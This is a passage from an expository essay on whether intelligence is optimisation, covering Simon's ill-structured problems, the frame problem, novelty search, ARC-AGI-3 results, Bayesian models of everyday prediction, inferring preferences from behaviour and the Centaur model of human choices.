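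The same work gives another reason why Joint AIXI is a poor model of an embedded agent. Joint AIXI considers only histories whose probabilities a program could approximate with estimates that rise towards the true value. Its own choices probably don't have this property, so the history it creates with its environment may not be among those it considers. An agent can't accurately predict a world containing itself if its hypotheses exclude agents like it, so an embedded theory has to include such agents in its hypotheses. A theory that does this must still choose a universal machine if it starts from Solomonoff's prior.

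### Computational dualism

Descartes thought of the mind as a separate substance that controls the body. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that theories of intelligent software make a similar mistake when they credit a program with intelligence of its own, because what a program does depends on the body that interprets it. Suppose a program consists of a single 1, and one robot's circuits respond to a 1 by turning towards the nearest dust, while another's respond by turning away. Only the first robot will clean the floor, though both run the same program.

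Bounded optimality largely escapes this charge because it always scores a program together with the machine that runs it. AIXI is more exposed, though in a slightly different way. It is a mathematical policy, so it responds to a given history in the same way whatever hardware carries it out. But the policy itself depends on the universal machine used to define its prior, and a dogmatic choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever exploring.

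Bennett proposes choosing the weakest constraint that fits the evidence, instead of the shortest description. A constraint is weaker if it permits more possibilities. Suppose you find a shop open on a Monday and closed on a Sunday. "It opens on Mondays" is shorter than "It opens every day except Sunday", but the longer statement permits six days instead of one, and is probably a better guide to whether the shop opens on Thursday. The longer statement is weaker in any language that can express both, because it permits everything the shorter one does and more. To that extent weakness is more objective than length, which would change if a language had a single short word for "every day except Sunday".

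When neither constraint includes the other, the ranking depends on the vocabulary. For example, if the Monday was dry and the Sunday was wet, "It opens on weekdays" and "It opens in dry weather" both fit.

| Vocabulary | Kinds of day | Permitted by "weekdays" | Permitted by "dry weather" |
|---|---|---|---|
| weekday or weekend; dry or wet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| seven named days; dry or wet | 14 | 10 | 7 |
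| weekday or weekend; sunny, overcast or wet | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The shop and the evidence are the same in every row, but "weekdays" is the weaker constraint in the second row and "dry weather" is the weaker one in the third. (Both sunny and overcast days are dry here.) Weighting the kinds of day by how often they occur would require a prior.

Preferring weak constraints leads to useful generalisation only if the vocabulary also excludes very narrow exceptions. Otherwise, the weakest constraint that fits the two visits is "It opens at all times except the Sunday when I found it closed", which gives no reason to expect it to be closed next Sunday. The choice of vocabulary therefore plays part of the role that the choice of universal machine plays in Solomonoff's prior.

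A defender of weakness can reply that an animal's body determines its vocabulary, since it can respond only to differences that its senses and nerves detect. This would be an improvement on having to choose a universal machine, because biologists can study an animal's eyes, while no experiment could reveal which machine is right. But an engineer who is still deciding which sensors to give a robot can't use its body to settle the vocabulary. And if two robots have different sensors, someone must choose a common vocabulary before comparing the weakness of what they have learned.

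## Problems that are not given in advance

A robot vacuum cleaner starts with a problem that its designer has stated, but people often have to work out what the problem is. A family that complains about lack of space could look for a bigger house, convert the loft, throw things away or persuade a grown-up son to move out. Once they decide to find the cheapest four-bedroom house within two miles of the school, a computer can do the search. Critics of the optimisation picture argue that the family used much of their intelligence to reach that decision, and that a theory which begins with a stated problem leaves this out.

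### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that computers could deal with unclear problems by methods that already existed. He listed six features that make a problem well structured:

- There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might consider on the way.
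- It can represent every move it might consider, including illegal ones.
- It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
- If its actions affect the outside world, it can predict their effects with complete accuracy.
- All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

Hadamard's conditions are about whether a problem's statement determines a stable answer, while Simon's are about whether a particular solver can use that statement. Under Simon's conditions, a problem can therefore be well structured for one solver and not for another.

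Very few real problems have all six features. In chess, the best move is well defined, but no computer can work it out in most positions, so a program maximises an approximate score. When the opponent makes an unexpected reply, the program has to start again from a position it hadn't planned for, and it can't take its last move back. Simon concluded, admitting a slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised for a solver.

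Simon's main example is an architect designing an original house. The client has specified a budget and a number of rooms, which leaves almost everything open. The roof could be a geodesic dome, and the walls could be marble or even ice. But the task reminds the architect of things to settle, such as the structure and the utilities. Considering the utilities, the architect thinks of plumbing, wiring and heating, and then of what the heating must do. Simon supposes that it must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, a difference of 75°F. If the walls and roof cover 4,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 British thermal units (BTU) an hour per degree of difference, the house loses 0.1 × 4,000 × 75 = 30,000 BTU an hour. The architect can now look for the cheapest heater with that output, which is an ordinary optimisation problem.

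Simon's proposed program has two parts that take turns. One works on the current well-structured problem. The other recognises familiar features of the design and retrieves related goals, constraints and options from a large memory, which changes the problem. The whole task is therefore "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". A robot could work similarly, revising its model of the world whenever an action had an unexpected result. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships in the early twentieth century. Specialist departments each worked on a fairly well-defined part, such as the guns or the engines, and then met to settle the conflicts between them.

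An architect who designs a house one decision at a time isn't solving one optimisation problem. A later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing. The order also matters, since starting with the façade leads to a different house from starting with the floor plan. Somebody could afterwards write down an objective that the finished house maximises, but it wouldn't explain the design, because nobody had that objective when the work began.

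Simon's account makes framing a problem look less mysterious, but it relies heavily on the memory. When someone designs a house, the memory has to bring up the heating and not the client's taste in music. Simon assumed that it would do this through stored rules, each linking a feature of the situation to something worth considering. He acknowledged that researchers had little experience of building such memories, and he left it to other work to explain how a program understands instructions or recognises objects.

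Simon also answered critics who thought that the real problem-solving is over once a problem has a clear structure. He replied that if they were right, only the first of several similar puzzles would be a problem for anyone. This is a good reply, since a second sudoku still takes work. But it doesn't show that framing is a small part of intelligence, and he agreed that much of the effort in problem-solving goes into structuring the problem.

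Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), published the same year, describes a harder case. It calls problems of social policy "wicked" because nobody can describe them definitively and a society with many different values has no undisputed public good. An architect who lacks a criterion can ask the client or consult a handbook, but a council deciding whether to build on a park can't look up what would be fair. A better memory would not give the council an agreed objective, because the residents disagree about what fairness requires.

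### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), one of the main works on expected utility. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which might be rotten. The numbers in brackets are invented utilities.

| Action | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
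|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

If the chance that the egg is rotten is 10%, the bowl is the best choice, with an expected utility of 9 against 8.8 for the saucer. At 20%, the saucer is better, with 8.6 against 8.

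The table leaves out almost everything about the cook's situation. Rotten eggs usually float, so the cook could test the egg in water. The neighbours might have eggs to spare, or a guest might be allergic to them. Savage called a simplified situation like the one in the table a small world. In a small world one can follow the proverb "look before you leap" and compare every option in advance. He thought it ridiculous to apply this proverb to one's whole life, and beyond anyone's power to plan even a picnic that way. He thought that choosing a suitable small world takes judgement and experience, and that nobody could state complete rules for it. His theory therefore applies only after somebody has drawn up the table.

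### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a similar difficulty when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. To prove that a person who looks up a telephone number can then make a call, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that might change, a programmer might need *n* times *m* statements about what each action leaves unchanged, or 100,000 statements for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

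Logicians later found more compact descriptions. In a method Raymond Reiter published in 1991, each fact needs only one rule covering all actions. Under this rule, the fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action did not make it false.

Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a system can tell which facts matter. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come with it. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions, and it has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. They teach a third robot to separate relevant consequences from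 irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still listing thousands of things to ignore. Reiter's rules would let each robot work out what will happen to the bomb, but wouldn't lead it to consider the bomb rather than the walls.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that relevance can't be reduced to rules. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horses' ages and past results. But it could matter that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. An experienced gambler would see the importance of such a fact on hearing it. A program with a rule to consider allergies only when certain plants grow near the track would need another rule for when to check for plants, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, skills and concerns make some things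 stand out without any rule.

This was a strong objection to programs that stored facts as separate sentences and searched through them. Neural networks don't work that way. Training sets a network's weights so that some features of the input affect the output more than others, and the network doesn't have to check each feature for relevance. But training may give too much weight to the wrong features. Some of the BERT copies learned to rely on which words two sentences shared and gave too little weight to who had visited whom.

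### From framing to "not computational"

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further than Dreyfus. They argue that agency and thought are fundamentally not computational. "Relevance realisation" is their name for picking out what matters in a situation, which they think every organism does, including bacteria. Their argument has five main premises:

- Organisms live in a large world, where the features that might matter form no definite set and may be infinite in number.
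- Relevant features have no essential property in common, so no general definition can pick them out.
- An algorithm works only within a frame of categories and rules that a programmer has supplied, directly or indirectly.
- Choosing a frame can't be an optimisation problem, because it would need its own set of candidates, which somebody would have to choose by solving a further problem, and so on for ever.
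- Organisms nevertheless manage to pick out what is relevant.

They conclude that relevance realisation is not an algorithm, and that computer programs can only mimic it. In their account, relevance depends on goals, and an organism's most basic goal comes from its need to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. The organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it continually change one another. For instance, a bacterium may find food and poison in the same direction, and whatever it does will change what it can do next. Organisms cope by balancing competing strategies, such as exploring and using what they have already found.

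The regress in the fourth premise would stop organisms as well as algorithms if every frame had to be chosen by solving an earlier problem. Organisms avoid it because evolution has given them ways of responding that they didn't have to choose. A bacterium, for example, uses the receptors it has without first surveying all possible ones. A program can avoid the regress in the same way, just as a bounded-optimal program runs for a certain time without separately computing how long to run.

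The fact that nobody formalised a problem in advance also doesn't show that no algorithm can solve it. Suppose an email filter learns which strings of characters distinguish the messages a user deletes. If fraudsters start writing about a new currency, the filter can learn that the currency's name is relevant, even if the programmer had never heard of it. The programmer only had to formalise a way of learning which strings are relevant. Jaeger and colleagues consider a similar case, a program that selects among several frames, and reply that it merely has a larger predefined frame. But the email filter's larger frame is "any string of characters", which covers every message anyone could type. An animal's senses also limit what it can respond to. If a frame as wide as the filter's still counts as a small world, it is unclear why the animal's doesn't.

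AIXI is a more extreme example, though no program can implement it exactly. Its designer doesn't have to foresee what will be relevant to it, because its hypotheses include environments nobody has thought of.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The analogy does little to support their conclusion, because the theorems don't show that people can recognise all the truths that a machine misses. In a footnote, they concede that other researchers had simulated a model of self-producing systems by the biologist Robert Rosen, who had claimed that such systems were not computable. They write that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is", and hold that a simulation leaves out how a living thing physically builds its own parts.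 Even if this is right, it doesn't show that a program must fail to find what is relevant to a task.

Their point about goals is more persuasive. A medical program can pick out the symptom that decides a diagnosis, but the diagnosis matters to the patient, not to the program. If "relevant" means relevant *to the system itself*, the system needs something at stake, and a score that an engineer assigned may not be enough. Jaeger and colleagues also have a good argument against treating evolution as one optimisation problem stated at the start. If new organisms create new goals and ways of acting, nobody could have listed all the candidates beforehand. But this could be true even if a computer could calculate every step of evolution.

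### Searching without the goal

Even when we can state a goal, scoring a solver on how close it is to that goal may not help it get there. A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when you pull, so you free your fingers by pushing them further in. A score based on the distance between your fingers would reward pulling. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a score deceptive because it leads the search away from the solution. They think scores are more likely to be deceptive when goals are more ambitious, because it is harder to know which intermediate steps to reward.

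They tested this with simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the goal. A small neural network used the readings to steer the robot and move it forward or backward. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. In one version of the experiment, the algorithm favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could get a good score by driving into one.

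The other version, novelty search, ignored the distance to the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. The novelty of a robot's behaviour *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where the μᵢ are the *k* most similar behaviours among the current robots and a permanent archive of earlier discoveries. In other words, novelty is the average distance to the nearest neighbours. Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots finished 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that finishes at 4 metres has a novelty of 1.5, and one that finishes at 10 metres has a novelty of 7.5. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there earns very little, and the search moves on.

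In the easier maze, novelty search needed on average about a third as many trials as a search guided by distance to the goal. In the harder maze, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, and the distance-guided search did so in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so guidance by distance was no better than no guidance.

One reply is that novelty is an objective too, and Lehman and Stanley do say that novelty search maximises a score. But a behaviour's score depends on what the search has already found, so finishing at 10 metres scores highly the first time and almost nothing after twenty robots have done it. In a textbook optimisation problem, each candidate has a fixed score. One could restore that form by scoring whole histories of the search, perhaps by how evenly they cover the maze, but the objective would then be to explore the maze, not to reach the goal.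 The experiment therefore doesn't refute the claim that intelligence is optimisation, but it does show that the score that best guides a search may differ from the one that defines success.

A defender of objectives could also blame the particular score. The straight-line distance to the goal ignores the walls, while the distance along the corridors would have led the robots past the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley answer that writing such a score requires knowing the route. The route is easy to find in a maze on a computer screen, but nobody can measure how many steps remain before someone builds an intelligent robot.

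Novelty search still needs human judgement about what counts as different, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure of novelty must suit the task. Comparing robots by where they finish makes sense in a maze, because the goal is a particular place. If the researchers had compared how many times each robot spun round, the search could have kept finding new numbers of spins while the robots stayed at the start. The walls also helped by limiting how many new places there were. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the harder maze, so that robots could wander outside, novelty search succeeded in only a few of its 40 runs.

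The method came from research on open-ended evolution, which tries to reproduce nature's continual creation of new forms. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) connected this aim with ambitious problems in machine learning. In Tierra, an earlier simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for resources on a virtual computer. Parasitic programs appeared, then programs immune to them, although nobody had set either as a goal. But Tierra and similar simulations eventually produced little that was new.

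Lehman and Stanley draw on the controversial view that natural selection isn't the main reason life became more complex. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that random change alone would produce some complex organisms, because life began near the minimum complexity of a cell and had little room to become simpler. If Gould was right, describing evolution as an optimiser of reproductive success leaves out much of how it produced complex animals, including intelligent ones. The maze experiment makes this view more plausible but isn't evidence about biology.

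People who search without a target can have the same advantage. For example, the website visitors who bred the picture of a skull had no picture to aim for. When researchers later gave the same algorithm some of the website's pictures as targets, it often failed to reproduce them.

### Games without instructions

If trained systems could solve only problems that somebody had spelled out, they should do badly at games with no instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of such games. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few controls, but must experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The April revision of the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model at the release was 0.50%.

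The scores then rose quickly. The Foundation reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). These scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so they are not percentages of games won.

The score of 62.7% came from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it plays. The Foundation considers the lower score the fair comparison with other models. The difference suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had seen. With the second harness, OpenAI's engineers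 may have partly decided for Astra what was worth keeping.

Even the lower score is strong evidence against the claim by Jaeger and colleagues that algorithms can't identify problems that nobody has precoded. Nobody told Astra the rules or the aim of any game. The developers optimised an objective in training, but that objective didn't state the problem in any new game. Optimising an objective specified in advance can thus produce a system that works out other problems for itself.

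Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the games are still small worlds. Each has a grid and a short list of controls, and its designer has decided what counts as winning. A player can also reasonably assume there is something to win, which isn't true of most situations in life. Astra had to discover an objective that already existed, as Simon's architect does when asking what the client wants. The games don't test whether a system can decide what is worth doing, or what to do when people can't agree on an aim.

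Most of the impressive results outside games have a similar limit. Genewein and colleagues list several achievements of current AI systems, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The original program largely defined the task, because the new version had to do the same things. In another of their examples, a system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Nobody had pointed out these flaws to the system, but they were of a kind that security experts already recognised.

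### Whether a benchmark can test framing

In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, the essayist Callum Hackett argues that no benchmark can be independent of its designer's purpose, and he calls the new games only a "new costume" for the old approach. He starts from the premise that a test of general intelligence has to contain problems that developers couldn't prepare for. But if developers know nothing about the test, he says, they can't reasonably build a system to pass it, and if they know enough to build one, they can guess what the test will contain.

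Results on the earlier ARC puzzles support his point about guessing. The winners of the 2024 competition scored 53.5% after training a language model on large numbers of puzzles they had generated, and then on variations of each test puzzle. The 2025 winners modified this system and scored 24% on a harder version, mainly by generating more and better practice puzzles. Chollet wanted to reward efficient learning, but the winning method relied on training with more data.

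Still, Hackett overstates the dilemma. A history exam can test whether students understand the subject even if they know the format and can guess some of the questions, as long as memorising answers to every possible question would be harder than learning history. How well the ARC games work as a test likewise depends on how much new games differ from those that developers can practise on. That is an empirical question, but a high score on unfamiliar games is useful evidence even without a full answer.

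Hackett's deeper objection is that any benchmark imposes an outside goal, while intelligent organisms have goals of their own. He compares training on rewards to breeding pigs to be fat, where the fatness shows the breeder's intelligence, not the pigs'. He concludes that reward signals prevent real intelligence from developing, because they replace the learner's goals with the developer's.

This treats having one's own goals and being able to work out a problem as the same thing. Somebody who plays an unfamiliar game only because a psychologist is paying them still has to discover the rules. AlphaZero's reward came entirely from its designers, but it found openings that they had neither taught it nor known about. Hackett expects any system that succeeds at the ARC-AGI-3 games to be merely simulating an agent, so no score on them could count against his view. Benchmarks therefore cannot test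 his view, though it may still be true.

He is more convincing when he says that intelligence includes finding problems as well as solving them. An approaching meteor threatens every animal in its path, but only people could recognise it beforehand as a problem to solve. A benchmark could test whether a system notices a meteor in a stream of astronomical data, but its designer would already have recognised meteors as a problem and decided to reward systems for noticing them.

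## Optimising and predictive models of human thought

Psychologists can avoid the difficulty of framing a problem by stating it themselves. They ask people to memorise digits, sort cards or choose between slot machines, and then compare their answers with the best possible ones, as calculated by a model. Even if the two agree, people's minds may not be solving the same optimisation problem as the model, because a model can match what people do without explaining how or why they do it.

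### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of any information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it follows. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

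Marr's example was a cash register. The computational explanation is that it adds prices because addition suits shopping. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill, paying in two lots should cost the same as paying in one, and returning an item should cancel its price. One register may add decimal digits from right to left while another uses binary numbers, and either could be made of gears or transistors.

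The regularisation formula for early vision is also a computational explanation. It defines the best scene for a given image but does not specify how a brain would find it.

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, a method for building such explanations. The theorist states the goal, describes the environment, makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's limits, and derives the best behaviour. If people behave differently, the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this method to forgetting in 1991, assuming that memory should keep available whatever a person is most likely to need. The longer a word had been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, with the chance falling quickly at first and then more slowly. People forget in much the same pattern. The match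 explains why forgetting at that rate would be useful, but not how the brain does it.

### A Bayesian model of everyday guesses

Many rational analyses use Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a weight for each hypothesis, called the prior, multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the new evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested such a model. They asked people, for example, how much a film that had earned $40 million so far would earn in total, or how long a 61-year-old man would live.

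Let *t* be the film's takings so far and *T* its total takings. The model assumes that you come across the film at a random point, so every value of *t* up to *T* is equally likely, and each has a probability proportional to 1/*T*. The model multiplies this by the prior. Film takings are very uneven, with many flops and a few huge hits, so suppose the prior is proportional to 1/*T*^1.5. The chance that the total will exceed some larger amount *x* is then (*t*/*x*)^1.5, which is 50% when *x* is about 1.59 times *t*, so a guess of 1.59*t* is as likely to be too low as too high.

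Lifespans cluster around an average instead. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, the same calculation gives a different pattern.

| Film's takings so far | Predicted total | Man's age now | Predicted lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $15.9 million | 18 | 71 |
| $40 million | $63.5 million | 61 | 77 |
| $100 million | $158.7 million | 96 | 101 |

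(The prediction for the 18-year-old is slightly below average because any one year makes up a larger share of a short life than of a long one.)

These priors use round numbers, whereas Griffiths and Tenenbaum took theirs from real records where they could. For most of their questions, people's median answer was close to the model's. In effect, people predicted a film's total takings by multiplying its takings so far, but did not predict a man's lifespan by multiplying his current age. They did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, overestimating their length.

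A good match in the median doesn't show that each person made a Bayesian calculation. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a group could produce the same accurate medians if each member knew only two examples of the quantity in question and applied a simple rule to them. The Bayesian model could therefore correctly describe the problem that the group's answers solve without describing how any individual reaches an answer.

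### Whether such models can fit anything

The film example also shows how a theorist could protect a model from failure. If people had multiplied the takings by 1.3 instead of 1.59, a prior proportional to 1/*T*^2.64 would have fitted them exactly. Every multiplier between 1 and 2 has a matching prior of this kind.

Changing the goal also changes the best guess. With the original prior, the best guess for the $40 million film is $63.5 million if the penalty for a mistake is proportional to its size. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the mistake, the best guess is the average of the possible totals, $120 million. If the goal is to pick the most probable total, the best guess is $40 million. A theorist who can choose the goal after seeing people's guesses can therefore call any of these answers optimal.

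Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), argue that this freedom to alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions makes Bayesian theories unfalsifiable. They think many of the important constraints on thought come from biology, evolution and how the brain processes information, rather than from what would be ideal for the task. Jones and Love made a related objection in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), comparing attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone with behaviourism, the school of psychology that avoided claims about inner processes. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds, through a series of case studies, that researchers can also choose which tasks to report and which model to apply to each.

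Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied to Jones and Love that nobody holds the view they attacked. They said Bayesian researchers do care about algorithms and neural circuits, use data about the environment when they have it, and compare rival models rigorously. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered Bowers and Davis similarly, and complained that the critics had not tested the Bayesian approach against specific alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues hold that when behaviour is the optimal solution to a problem, it can be explained teleologically, meaning by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis responded that, in practice, researchers also treat a successful model as evidence that people are close to optimal.

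The film model stands up fairly well to the charge because its prior came from box-office records, so people's answers could have contradicted the model. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked how long a caller already on hold would have to wait. They had no records of real waiting times, so they inferred the prior that would make people's answers optimal. That prior may be correct, but the same answers can't also confirm it. The charge therefore has to be judged separately for each model, by checking which assumptions the researchers fixed before they saw the answers.

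### Adding the cost of thinking

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) starts from the problem that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. Some researchers narrow the possibilities with assumptions about what the mind can do, and others with principles of rationality. Resource-rational analysis combines the two. Lieder (2020) defines a rational person as one whose mental strategies make the best use of limited time and brainpower, adapting Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people. The theorist lists the strategies a mind could use and looks for the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and brainpower it uses.

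This can make some well-known biases look sensible, such as anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose someone's starting number is 16 too high, and each round of thought halves the remaining error but adds a time penalty equivalent to an error of 1.5. The error plus the penalty is 7 after two rounds (4 + 3), 6.5 after three (2 + 4.5) and 7 after four (1 + 6). The best strategy is to stop after three rounds, with an estimate that is still 2 too high. If the time penalty doubles, it is best to stop after two rounds, with an error of 4. The theory thus predicts that people in a hurry will be more biased, which an experiment could disprove.

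The cost of thinking is another number that a theorist can adjust. If people's estimates turned out to be 8 too high, a cost of 5 per round would make that error optimal too. To avoid this, the theorist has to measure the cost separately, or estimate it in one task and keep it fixed in the next.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

If someone's choice looks bad by the theorist's standard, the person may be choosing badly or may want something else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can never tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. Their concern was machines that learn what people want by watching them and then act on what they learn.

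Suppose someone takes cake whenever they can choose between cake and fruit. They may prefer cake and choose well, prefer fruit and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and take cake out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is, as when a person takes cake out of habit, whether or not they want it.

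Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The theorem also weakens one answer to the objection that any behaviour maximises something. Checking whether a squirrel stops gathering nuts when it is full tests a claim about its reward only if we assume the squirrel is good at getting what it wants.

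Preferring simple hypotheses, the usual response to a no-free-lunch result, does not work here. Any planner and reward function that together fit a person's behaviour already contain the person's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A few more instructions can turn that policy into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, paired with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one that fits. Similarly, reversing both parts of "likes cake, chooses well" gives "dislikes cake, chooses as badly as possible", which fits the same behaviour and needs very little extra code.

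The true explanation is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify people's biases exactly. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would have to include such details and explain which of them are mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation was a single symbol. As with AIXI's universal machine, there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

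An assumption about either wants or skill can separate the two. The most common is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones. In a standard version, the probability of taking cake over fruit is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the person values cake than fruit and β is how reliably they act on their values. If they take cake 88% of the time, βΔ is about 2. That could mean that β is 1 and Δ is 2, or that β is −1 and Δ is −2. Assuming that β is positive rules out the second case, so the person prefers cake. We still can't tell whether β is 1 and Δ is 2 or the reverse, but this matters less because rescaling someone's values doesn't change their order.

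Noisy rationality gives the wrong answer when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Under this model, someone who is trying to give up sugar but eats cake every evening appears to want the cake very much. A better model might include particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, or might count the person's regret as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as acting rationally. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions that did not come from observation alone.

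Resource-rational analysis could supply such an assumption, namely that people make the best use of their limited minds. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this would work as a general method. It would be extremely hard to carry out, and a theorist who assumed that people were well adapted to their ancestors' environment would mistake evolution's goals for people's own.

### Prediction without a stated problem

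A model can also predict what people do without any claim about what they want. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model designed to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

The researchers first assembled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as English text. One text, for example, describes two slot machines, then lists each choice the participant made and how many points it won. They then trained the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict the participants' choices. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one processor.

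This training is itself an optimisation problem, but its objective is to predict each participant's next choice, whatever the participant was trying to do. Centaur therefore includes no theory of what problem people are solving in any of the experiments.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, such as choosing between gambles or sorting objects into categories. Each model's score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.44 typically assigned the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and one that scores 0.56 about 57%.

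| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other rows of the table cover experiments that were not in its training data. The second row uses a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships looking for treasure. The third row uses a task with three slot machines. Psych-101 had no such tasks, but it did have tasks with two and with more than three, so this is a less demanding test of novelty than it may seem.

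In these tests, Centaur saw each person's real earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also had it play using its own earlier choices instead. In one slot-machine task it averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. In the spaceship task, some runs repeated choices that had been rewarded, some worked out which ship leads to which planet, and some mixed the two, as people also do. A preprint of the article, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), reports a further test on response times. People tend to take longer over choices that are harder to predict, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 58% of the variation in response times in a statistical model, compared with 38% for the specialised models' uncertainty.

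### Shortcuts and strange behaviour

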